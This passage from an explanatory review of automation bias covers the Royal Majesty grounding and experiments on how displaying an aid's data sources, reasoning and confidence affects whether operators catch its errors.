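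Telling people about automation bias can also help, though less. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which students did the simulated flight task alone or in pairs. A third of them received the usual instruction that they *could* verify the aid's prompts. Another third were told that they *must* verify every prompt. The rest were told the same, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with each prompt.

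According to Skitka, students with the usual instruction followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, not a significant improvement, and those who had the errors explained to them followed 2.59. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member significantly affected either kind of error, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve and so could not watch the instruments full-time.

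*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results and the Berlin results are both compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Even the students who had learned exactly which errors to expect followed 43 per cent of the wrong prompts, though the same screen showed the correct readings.

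## Showing an aid's sources and current state

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought it was 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the autopilot was steering by estimated positions, but its map looked exactly as it did with good satellite data. The NTSB found that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours.

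The officers lacked information about the state of their navigation system. Information about an aid's state covers which data the aid is using, where the data come from, how old and complete they are, and which mode the aid is in. It differs from an explanation of the aid's reasoning, which describes what the aid does with the data.

### How the *Royal Majesty* lost its position

The ship had two position receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other using Loran-C, an older system based on radio stations on land. The crew had set the autopilot to take its position from the GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, and some 20 minutes later the receiver lost the satellite signal permanently. It switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known position. These estimates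 did not account for the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west-south-west.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. Its screen, 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. It marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. It also closed a switch that could set off an external alarm.

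None of these signals reached an officer sitting at the main console, where nothing showed that the source had changed. The receiver was in the chart room behind the console, too far away for the officer to read the letters or easily hear the chirp. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the invalid marker, because they expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellites to send blank or unchanging positions. The installer had never connected an alarm to the switch.

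| Equipment on the bridge | Where its position came from | What it revealed about the lost signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | Dead reckoning, once the signal failed | "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, and one brief chirp |
| Map on the main console | GPS receiver | Nothing |
| Paper chart with hourly fixes | GPS receiver | Nothing |
| Position-fix alarm | GPS receiver, compared with the autopilot's own dead reckoning | Nothing |
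| Loran-C receiver | Radio stations on land | A different position, for anyone who compared the two |

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, apparently as a check on the automation. But they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. The position-fix alarm had a similar flaw. It sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres, but once the receiver and autopilot were both using dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, their positions could hardly differ. The master visited the bridge twice that evening and saw that the chart and the map both put the ship on its track, but both positions came from the same receiver.

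The distance to the chart room explains why the officers missed the chirp, but it is a weaker explanation for why they missed the letters, because between them they must have read coordinates off the receiver about 30 times after it lost its signal. They all testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters on earlier voyages, but not on this one. The NTSB concluded that they had apparently read the coordinates without paying attention to the letters. Similarly, some of the Berlin students opened a reading but did not take it in.

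The officers may have expected a more obvious sign of a GPS fault, because when the signal had been poor in the past, the map had usually jumped about and the position-fix alarm had sounded. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of a fault and the alarm was a backup, but the officers had come to rely on the backup alone. The NTSB calls this a *primary/backup inversion*, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980).

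The Loran-C receiver showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer, who had the watch before, testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the buoy he passed at about 19:20 was probably 15 miles from the one he thought it was. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

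Even without a better display, the crew could have discovered that the ship was off course. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane do not normally see, but the second officer took no action. He also told the master that he had seen a buoy he had not seen, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Someone had left the depth alarm at its setting for use in port, which prevented it from sounding. The NTSB's statement of probable cause therefore lists the officers' over-reliance on automation, their training and the second officer's inaction alongside the design of the equipment.

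The investigators still thought a different design might have prevented the grounding. In a *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the autopilot's manufacturer, the NTSB asked for systems that compare independent receivers and alert the crew to any change in the accuracy, source or mode of the position data. In another *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it asked the marine electronics industry for critical alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and for a standard way to mark positions that come from dead reckoning. These measures make a change of state hard to miss, and comparing receivers also automates part of the cross-check. An autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C would have found the discrepancy without an officer looking for it.

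### Experiments with a diversion-planning aid

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could see almost no information about the aid's current state. In *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation* (2015), Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues tested whether pilots would detect poor data if an aid showed them more information. They reported the work again in a 2017 journal article, *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*.

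The participants were airline transport pilots. The aid, much like the one in the Northfield example, helped them decide when and where to divert a flight and offered a ranked set of plans. It also helped them consider how a diversion would affect the airline's later schedules for aircraft, crews, maintenance and passengers, according to *Information Automation*, a web page from the Iowa State University laboratory where Rachel Dudley developed the aid. The researchers varied the display's automation visibility and the quality of the aid's information, so that some information was missing in some cases.

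Pilots found poor information hard to detect, even at the highest level of visibility. When information was missing and their workload was high, they tended to choose the aid's top plan even though it was not the best. Poor information lowered their trust in the aid, but greater visibility offset this loss.

Designers often want pilots to trust their aids, but an aid with poor data deserves less trust than one with good data, so the drop in trust was appropriate. Visibility raised trust again without improving the data. This would have been harmless if the pilots had also used the extra information to find gaps in the data and work around them, but they still had difficulty finding the gaps. The display may therefore have reassured the pilots when they had reason to be wary.

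The formula for the value of a check shows how such reassurance can lead operators to skip a check they should make. Suppose that missing weather data raise the chance of a wrong Northfield recommendation from 0.05 to 0.20, with the other values as before. A check is now worth 16 − 0.8 = 15.2 units. Even if opening the weather page takes a busy crew 4 units of effort, twice the usual amount, they should still do it. But if they believe the aid is as reliable as ever, they will value the check at 3.05 units and skip it. State information is useful chiefly because it can show operators that *p* has risen, and a display fails to do this if it leaves their estimate unchanged.

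Dorneich and colleagues attribute the choice of the top plan to over-trust, but the pilots' workload could also explain it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, and a pilot with no time to compare plans may take the first on the list without trusting it much. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the 2017 article refers to the workload that pilots reported. Pilots may have felt overloaded because they struggled to make sense of incomplete plans.

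The researchers advise designers to weigh the benefit of any information added to help pilots understand the aid against the time and attention needed to process it. A display that reports the state of every input could add to the workload pilots were under when they accepted the top plan.

Visibility may have helped so little partly because pilots have few ways to tell from the cockpit that schedule data, such as a figure for missed connections, are wrong. They can check a forecast more easily, by comparing it with a fresh weather report. Missing data are also a problem, because a pilot can know that an item is missing without knowing which plan would be best if it were included.

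A designer could ease that second difficulty by showing whether the gap could change the ranking. Suppose the aid scores Northfield at 80 points and a second airport at 76, with no crosswind report for Northfield. If the worst plausible crosswind would lower Northfield's score by 3 points, it stays first and the crew can ignore the gap. If it would lower the score by 10, the order could reverse and the crew should find out the wind before they turn. A label that says only "wind data missing" looks the same in both cases, and a crew who have often seen it when the gap made no difference may stop reading it.

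Visibility is also hard to study on its own, because a display that shows more usually becomes more complicated. In *Flight deck information automation*, Dillard, Dorneich and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to study visibility and functional complexity together, aiming to inform design recommendations. They tested prototype displays for oceanic in-trail procedures, which let an aircraft change altitude past others on the same track. Separating the two effects requires four displays, with a low-visibility and a high-visibility version of both a simple and a complex display. An experimenter who compared only a simple display that showed little with a complex one that showed a lot could find no difference even if visibility helped, because the added complexity might cancel the benefit.

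### Tracing data through the flight deck

Pilots of modern airliners face a problem similar to that of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* that aircraft computers combine readings from several sensors and often switch between sources without the pilots' knowledge. Many aircraft have *synoptic pages*, which are diagrams of systems such as the hydraulics or fuel, but few of these diagrams show where the flight data come from or which automated functions depend on those data.

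NASA's System Interaction Synoptic, also called the System Interactive Synoptic, is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a diagram with lines running from the aircraft's data sources to each pilot's displays and to the automation. Green lines mark valid data, white lines usable data of lower quality, and amber lines invalid data. If both air data computers fail, for example, their boxes turn amber. White lines show that the displays are using backup values, with airspeed calculated from the wing's angle to the airflow and altitude from GPS. Amber labels mark the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other functions that no longer work.

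A single diagram like NASA's, which shows the working and failed parts together, may be easier to use than a series of messages. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart in 2010, worked through a long stream of alerts about failed systems. The crew made better progress once they set the alerts aside and asked what was still working.

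NASA tested the design in three simulator experiments with 68 airline pilots in 34 crews. In the second experiment, ice blocked the airspeed and altitude sensors during a descent. A message reading "UNRELIABLE AIRSPEED" came on and the autopilot stopped working, so one pilot flew by hand while the crew worked through a six-page checklist. Crews finished in an average of 9 minutes 21 seconds with the diagram and a shortened checklist, compared with 12 minutes 25 seconds with the standard checklist and no diagram.

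Etherington and colleagues also report that crews were less confused about the effects of the failures, and that they often pointed at the diagram instead of reading lines of text aloud. In the first experiment, the pilots flying rated the system 80 out of 100 and the pilots monitoring rated it 86.5. The ratings fell to 67.5 and 70.4 in the second, when pilots had learned about the diagram in a classroom but had not practised with it in the simulator. After the researchers added simulator practice, the ratings rose to 75.3 and 85.5. The checklist had also changed between the first two experiments, so training may explain only part of the fall.

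These results provide little evidence on whether the diagram helps pilots detect bad data. The crews always used it with a shortened checklist, and in the first experiment the shortened versions had 432 fewer lines of text in all, so some of the time saved must have come from having less to read. More importantly, a warning message alerted the crews to the failure before they turned to the diagram. The experiments tested how well crews dealt with a known fault, whereas the pilots in the diversion study had to notice the fault themselves.

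A status display also depends on the equipment to detect its own faults. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver detected that it had lost its satellites, and a better link would have passed that information to the console. But when ice, insects or tape left on after maintenance block a sensor, the aircraft's computers may treat its false readings as valid. Etherington and colleagues cite an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008 after two of its three angle sensors froze. The two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers rejected the reading from the one that worked. A diagram that coloured its lines by this comparison could have shown the false data in green.

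Operators who see that two sources disagree still have to work out which one is right. In 1991 the crew of a corporate jet saw the first officer's airspeed reading climb while the captain's fell. The captain's instrument had malfunctioned on the previous flight, so they assumed it was wrong again. But the first officer's instrument was the faulty one, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered control.

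Pilots can resolve such a conflict by checking the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose) and engine power, which do not depend on either airspeed sensor. An aircraft of a given weight flies at a fairly predictable speed for a given pitch and power. After watching crews work through the checklists in the first experiment, the NASA team added the expected pitch and power settings to the diagram, and several pilots specifically mentioned that these were a great help. Crews can use the settings to test the computers' conclusions about the data, which the coloured lines show.

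## Showing an aid's reasoning

A crew who know that the Northfield aid is using a two-hour-old forecast still cannot tell how much the forecast affected the ranking. To show them, a designer has to display the aid's reasoning. Many experiments on such displays draw on the *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model sorts information about an aid into three levels:

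- Level 1 is the aid's goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal.
- Level 3 is the outcome the aid predicts if the operator follows the proposal, and how uncertain that prediction is.

Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively, so a Level 3 display also contains the first two.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested these levels with a task in which people send one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes one version. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel consumption and a discoverability score, which rates how easily outsiders could find it. Lower figures are better on all three, and their weights vary by mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as rain, change its figures.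 An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B.

In the invented mission below, a storm on Vehicle 1's route adds eight minutes to its journey.

| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (minutes) | 45% | 30 before the storm, 38 after | 34 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 35 |
| Fuel | 10% | 20 | 25 |

Without the storm, Vehicle 1 is better on travel time and fuel, which together carry 55 per cent of the weight. With the storm, Vehicle 1 is better only on fuel, and Vehicle 2 wins with 90 per cent of the weight. If the Recommender misses the storm, it will propose the wrong vehicle.

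A Level 1 display shows the proposal and the importance the aid gave to each factor, and nothing on it looks wrong. At Level 2, a table labels Vehicle 1 "better" on travel time and fuel, and a bar chart shows the hazards the aid took into account. The storm symbol is missing from Vehicle 1's travel-time bar, which means the aid left the storm out when it assessed that vehicle's travel time. At Level 3, the chart also gives the aid's predicted travel time of 30 minutes.

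To catch the error, the participant has to compare the chart with the map, which shows the storm on the route. Someone who reads only the chart will see a consistent case for the wrong vehicle, whose travel-time bar is outlined in green. A display of an aid's reasoning includes the aid's mistakes, so it helps people who check it against other information but may mislead others. In this task, the map and the list of hazards are on the same screen as the recommendation at every level of transparency. The experiments therefore vary how well people can understand the aid, but not how easily they can reach the underlying data.

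Researchers differ on what information belongs at each level of transparency. For Tatasciore and colleagues, Level 2 includes the hazards that the aid considered. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) adds them only in its Level 3 display. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme whose highest level is an estimate of the aid's confidence in its advice. Two experiments on "high transparency" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

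### Less checking, or less need to check?

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured checking directly in a similar vehicle task. The aid sometimes gave wrong advice, and participants could pay to verify it with a calculator. Some participants had a more transparent aid than others, and the researchers varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

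Participants with the more transparent aid used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate, and they did not report a lower workload. When the stakes were higher, participants verified more of the advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload. High-stakes decisions took longer than low-stakes ones with the less transparent aid, but not with the more transparent one.

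Johnson found that stakes had the opposite effect in the task with the invented bone disease. The calculator may explain the difference, because it gave people in the vehicle task a fairly decisive check, while Johnson's participants could only look more closely at the pictures. But the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Loft and colleagues regard the drop in checking as a benefit, since people paid for fewer checks and made equally accurate decisions. Paying to redo sums that a chart already shows may be a waste, but those sums are the aid's own, and a calculator gives an independent answer. People might have stopped using the calculator because the display made the aid look dependable, in which case they had given up a safeguard.

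Overall accuracy cannot show which interpretation is right. Suppose an aid gives 75 sound recommendations and 25 wrong ones. If a more transparent display leads people to accept three more of the sound ones and three more of the wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same. That change would be harmless if both kinds of mistake were equally serious, but not on a flight deck, where following wrong advice can be far more harmful than rejecting good advice.

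It would help to know which checks people dropped. The invented figures below show two ways calculator use could fall from 40 to 24 missions in 100.

| | Checks on 75 sound recommendations | Checks on 25 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Less transparent aid | 30 | 10 |
| More transparent aid, better-aimed checking | 14 | 10 |
| More transparent aid, less checking throughout | 18 | 6 |

In the second row, people use the display to work out which recommendations need the calculator, so they check less without skipping any check that could have exposed an error. In the third row, they skip four of the ten checks that could have exposed one. The total number of checks is the same in both rows, so a lower rate of verification could reflect either pattern.

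Eye tracking would provide further evidence. If people had stopped using the calculator and were instead checking the chart against the map by eye, they should spend more time looking back and forth between the two. Experimenters could also plant errors that the chart does not reveal, such as a mistake in adding up the weights. If people with the more transparent aid missed more of these errors, the chart would have reassured them about a part of the reasoning it did not show.

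### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

In later experiments with the vehicle task, transparency did improve accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 100 missions with a Level 1 display and 100 with a display showing all three levels. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and students had up to 25 seconds for each decision.

The researchers reported correct rejections separately from the *hit rate*, which is the share of correct advice that people accept. From these two rates they calculated two further measures, which come from signal detection theory:

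d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, and F is the share of wrong advice that people accept, or one minus the correct-rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well people tell good advice from bad. *Bias*, c, is how far they lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, regardless of whether the advice is good. A negative c means they lean towards agreeing.

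| Average per participant | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. In 100 missions, students made about four more correct decisions with high transparency, and almost all of the increase came from accepting correct recommendations. They rejected roughly 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

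The students became better at telling good advice from bad but caught no more of the bad, because they also became more inclined to agree. Both changes led them to accept more of the right advice, but their effects on wrong advice cancelled out. Based on the group averages, the students would have refused about 77 per cent of the wrong advice if they had gained the same sensitivity without becoming more inclined to agree.

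The students still accepted 27 per cent of the wrong advice, but this would not have been apparent from their overall rate of agreement. That rate rose from about 71.5 per cent to 75 per cent, which exactly matches the aid's reliability and could be mistaken for perfect calibration.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that their group found the same combination of better sensitivity and a stronger tendency to agree in two earlier experiments. They also cite a less favourable experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid and worse at judging when they should, so both sensitivity and correct rejections fell.

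In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let some people choose how much of an aid's reasoning to see, which meant they could ask for the reasoning only when they wanted to check it. These people used the aid no more accurately than people with a fixed level of transparency.

### When the aid rarely errs

People have good reason to stay alert when an aid is wrong one time in four. Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency still helps when errors are rarer. They had 193 people each complete 120 missions with an aid that was correct on either 65 or 90 per cent of them.

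Both groups' displays labelled the better vehicle on each factor and showed the aid's final scores. The more transparent display also showed which hazards the aid had considered and how much each had changed a score. Participants had to choose a vehicle and state whether the aid's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when someone both accepted a correct recommendation and judged the information correctly, so people could not score well just by agreeing.

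By this strict standard, the hit rate rose from 88 per cent with the less transparent display to 94 per cent with the more transparent one. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds, down from 18, and people rated their workload slightly lower. The benefit was greatest with the less reliable aid. With the less transparent display, people made poorer use of that aid's good advice than of the more reliable aid's, but the more transparent display removed this gap. Seeing the calculation seems to have helped people recognise good advice from an aid they had reason to doubt.

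Transparency had no overall effect on how often people correctly rejected wrong advice. People with the more transparent display rejected 76 per cent of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. People with the less transparent display rejected a similar share of the more reliable aid's wrong advice, 67 per cent, so the added transparency neither caused this weakness nor prevented it.

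Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the chart less closely when the aid was usually right. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The fall from 76 to 65 per cent was significant in a planned comparison, but the test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not significant. Each person with the more reliable aid also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so their rates are based on few cases.

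The researchers add that they cannot tell from their data whether people skipped the chart or looked at it without understanding it. They recommend tracking eye movements or hiding the information until people uncover it, much as the Berlin group did with its spacecraft readings. Knowing which happened would help a designer decide whether to give people a reason to look at the chart or to make the chart clearer.

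### Showing how confident the aid is

If people check less because an aid is usually right, a designer could tell them when it is more likely to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent respectively, and the aid was right at those rates.

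With the losses from the Northfield example, a check is worth 7.1 units when the advice is 90 per cent certain and 31.4 units when it is 60 per cent certain. A student who saw "somewhat confident" therefore had much more to gain from examining the map.

| | No confidence labels | All missions with labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
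| Correct-rejection rate | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |

The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust at either level of transparency. Students did take longer over low-confidence recommendations and reject them more readily. But their sensitivity was about the same for both labels (1.87 for "somewhat" and 1.80 for "highly"), so the labels changed how readily they accepted advice without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A confidence label can indicate that a recommendation needs checking, but it doesn't show what the aid has overlooked.

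McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better result with pilots deciding how to deal with ice on their aircraft. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe the study, some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence in each case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias, but many said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, which led them to reject some correct advice.

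That rule can reduce the number of correct decisions. In the vehicle task, each set of 100 missions contained 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations, of which 30 were right. Someone who rejected all 50 and accepted the rest would catch 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations but make only 65 correct decisions, compared with 75 for someone who accepted everything. The rule makes sense only if following wrong advice is considerably worse than rejecting good advice, as it may be when ice is building up on a wing.

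The two studies may have reached different results because they made different comparisons. McGuirl and Sarter compared showing the aid's changing confidence with showing a single figure for its overall reliability. The students in the vehicle task could also check every recommendation against the map, so a label may have added little to what they could find out themselves.

Other evidence is also mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms that only distinguished normal from abnormal. They also cite Bartlett and McCarley, who had people judge, with advice from an aid, whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Numerical estimates of the aid's certainty, given as ratings, odds or percentages, did not help people use its advice.

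Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence ratings in a ship-steering task. Fifty-six students had to avoid a collision with the help of an aid called Caskade, which recommended turning left or right and was correct in 24 of 32 cases. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. These students followed 76.2 per cent of its correct advice, compared with 74.5 per cent for students without the ratings. They also followed 60.6 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 51.3 per cent.

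Neither difference was significant. The rate of correct rejections was lower with the ratings (39.4 per cent) than without them (48.7 per cent), so there is no sign that the ratings helped students catch errors. This estimate is imprecise, however, because each student saw only eight wrong recommendations.

Part of the problem was that Caskade's confidence ratings fell with its accuracy, but by much less. On the hardest problems it was wrong 41 per cent of the time but displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent, while on the easiest it was never wrong but displayed 75 to 80 per cent. Students seemed to notice the difficulty in other ways, since across both groups they followed 80.6 per cent of the advice on easy problems and 64.3 per cent on hard ones.

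### Explaining the aid before people use it

Designers can also explain an aid's reasoning in training, without changing the display. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that Caskade took account of safety, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. These rules usually favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, so a correct recommendation to turn left can look like a mistake.

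Students followed 61 per cent of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48 per cent in an earlier study, in which the aid had ignored the rules, and attribute the increase to the explanation. Students also followed less of the wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85 in the earlier study. This would be an unusually good result, because people would have both accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice.

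The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers changed both how the aid worked and what they told people about it, and they compared students from two separate studies. Elsewhere in the paper, they also give the earlier rate for left turns as 63 per cent, which would mean there was no increase. Within the new experiment, students could hardly tell good advice from bad, following 72 per cent of correct recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of wrong ones.

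### Can operators have too much to read?

Reading an explanation takes attention that an operator may not have to spare. Patton and colleagues had 126 people recruited online move a ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, which made people faster and more accurate. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the aid's choice, but the explanation had little effect on any measure of performance.

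Patton and colleagues point out that people may ignore written explanations when they are busy with the task. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that their display saved time because it used icons and charts, whereas most earlier researchers had used text. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this view, since a highlighted path reduced over-reliance and a written version of the same path did not. Designers who want people to use an aid's reasoning should probably draw it beside the data it refers to.

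Extra information burdens operators more in some tasks than in others. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* describes an aid that managed a team of vehicles defending a base. People performed better when they could see its reasoning and uncertainties, and they did not report a significantly higher workload, although they took longer to respond. Bond and Glenister compared three levels of transparency in a fishing task and found no effect on performance or situation awareness. Participants became overwhelmed as the information increased. Patton and colleagues also cite experiments, including some by Wright and colleagues, in which transparency brought no improvement.

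The strongest recommendation against transparency comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 Army aviators on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel at the same time. When a model estimated that their workload was too high, the system either suggested automating one of these tasks or took it over.

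In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload, impaired multitasking and monitoring, and weakened situation awareness. It had no significant effect on trust. They advise designers to hide such information by default and show it selectively or when a pilot asks.

Some averages in the researchers' report conflict with this conclusion. The aviators did understand the current situation slightly less well with the panel, but they averaged 0.63 out of 1 for predicting what would happen next, compared with 0.29 without it. They also scored higher on multitasking and on watching the lights with the panel, and rated their workload almost the same in both conditions (about 61 out of 100). Until the researchers explain the conflict, the study is weak evidence for hiding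 an aid's reasoning.

The panel also let aviators adjust how the system made its decisions, so any extra work could have come from the controls as well as the information. Vogl and colleagues did not measure whether aviators accepted wrong advice, so their results provide little evidence about checking. An operator who catches more errors might well report a higher workload, as people did in the vehicle task when the stakes were high.

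### Reviews and the problem of averaging

Reviewers of this literature have mostly reached favourable conclusions about transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed studies of transparency, situation awareness, workload and performance. Tatasciore and colleagues cite their review, along with others, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing decisions or adding to workload. Patton and colleagues conclude from the reviews that performance usually improves when people can see an aid's reasoning, but generally not when they can see only its plan.

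In a meta-analysis, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and increased situation awareness and people's dependence on the aid. The size of the benefit is less clear, because Pharmer and colleagues later describe the effect on accuracy as large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion. They describe the effect on speed as medium and, in the discussion, the effect on compliance as medium to large.

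If the effect on compliance is larger than the effect on accuracy, the pattern resembles the one in the vehicle task, where people became more accurate but also more inclined to agree with the aid. Greater dependence helps when people have been rejecting good advice, but it is dangerous when they have been accepting bad advice.

A review that treats "performance" as a single outcome can hide this difference, because correct advice is usually far more common than wrong advice. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, lists operator performance as one outcome alongside response time, situation awareness, usability and workload. An improvement in operator performance could come from more hits, more correct rejections or both.

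Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and a more transparent display raises the hit rate (good recommendations accepted) from 85 to 95 per cent but lowers the correct-rejection rate (bad recommendations refused) from 70 to 50 per cent. Over 100 recommendations, operators accept nine more of the 90 good ones but refuse two fewer of the ten bad ones, so overall accuracy rises from 83.5 to 90.5 per cent. An experimenter would record a clear improvement, and many kinds of work would benefit. For a crew choosing where to land, however, accepting two more bad recommendations could matter more than accepting nine more good ones.

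Sargent and colleagues examined both normal performance and responses to automation failures, and found benefits in each. Their results are more encouraging than those of the vehicle experiments, but responding to a failure can include recovering after an alarm or an obvious malfunction. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had no such prompt, and neither does a participant whose bar chart omits a storm.

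## Giving evidence with or without a recommendation

In the vehicle experiments, people saw the aid's reasoning beside its recommendation. A designer can also show only the evidence, or withhold the recommendation until operators have formed their own view. Both approaches aim to make operators weigh the evidence before a recommendation can affect how they read it.

### How an answer changes the reading

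Suppose two crews see the same table of four airports, with the distance, runway length and current visibility for each. The first crew gets no recommendation, so they have to compare the airports and will probably notice the poor visibility at Northfield. The second crew sees Northfield highlighted as the recommendation. They can check only whether Northfield looks acceptable, and may stop reading once the distance and runway seem fine.

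A recommendation also leads operators to expect particular readings, which may be why three of the Berlin students reported normal nitrogen flow when the aid's wrong diagnosis implied it.

Radiologists can be swayed in this way even when they can see the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

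Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences probably overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised the higher figures and radiologists would have misread some of the images unaided.

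### The same charts with and without advice

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, used the vehicle task to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of advice. Each of 142 students completed 120 missions, 60 with a recommended vehicle and 60 without. The researchers also divided the students into three groups, which had different amounts of additional information throughout:

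- 46 students had only the map, the vehicles' figures and the weight of each factor.
- 48 also had charts of each vehicle's scores after the aid had allowed for hazards.
- 48 had charts that also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed a score.

The aid recommended the better vehicle on 82.5 per cent of missions. On the rest, it missed or miscalculated a hazard badly enough to recommend the wrong vehicle. It also made smaller errors on some missions where its recommendation was correct. The charts contained the same kinds of error whether or not a recommendation came with them. After choosing a vehicle, students with charts had three seconds to say whether the aid's information was accurate.

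| Average per student | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the information judged correctly (chart groups) | 94% | 93% |
| Time to a correct decision | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Usability rating out of 100 (chart groups) | 58.5 | 61.5 |

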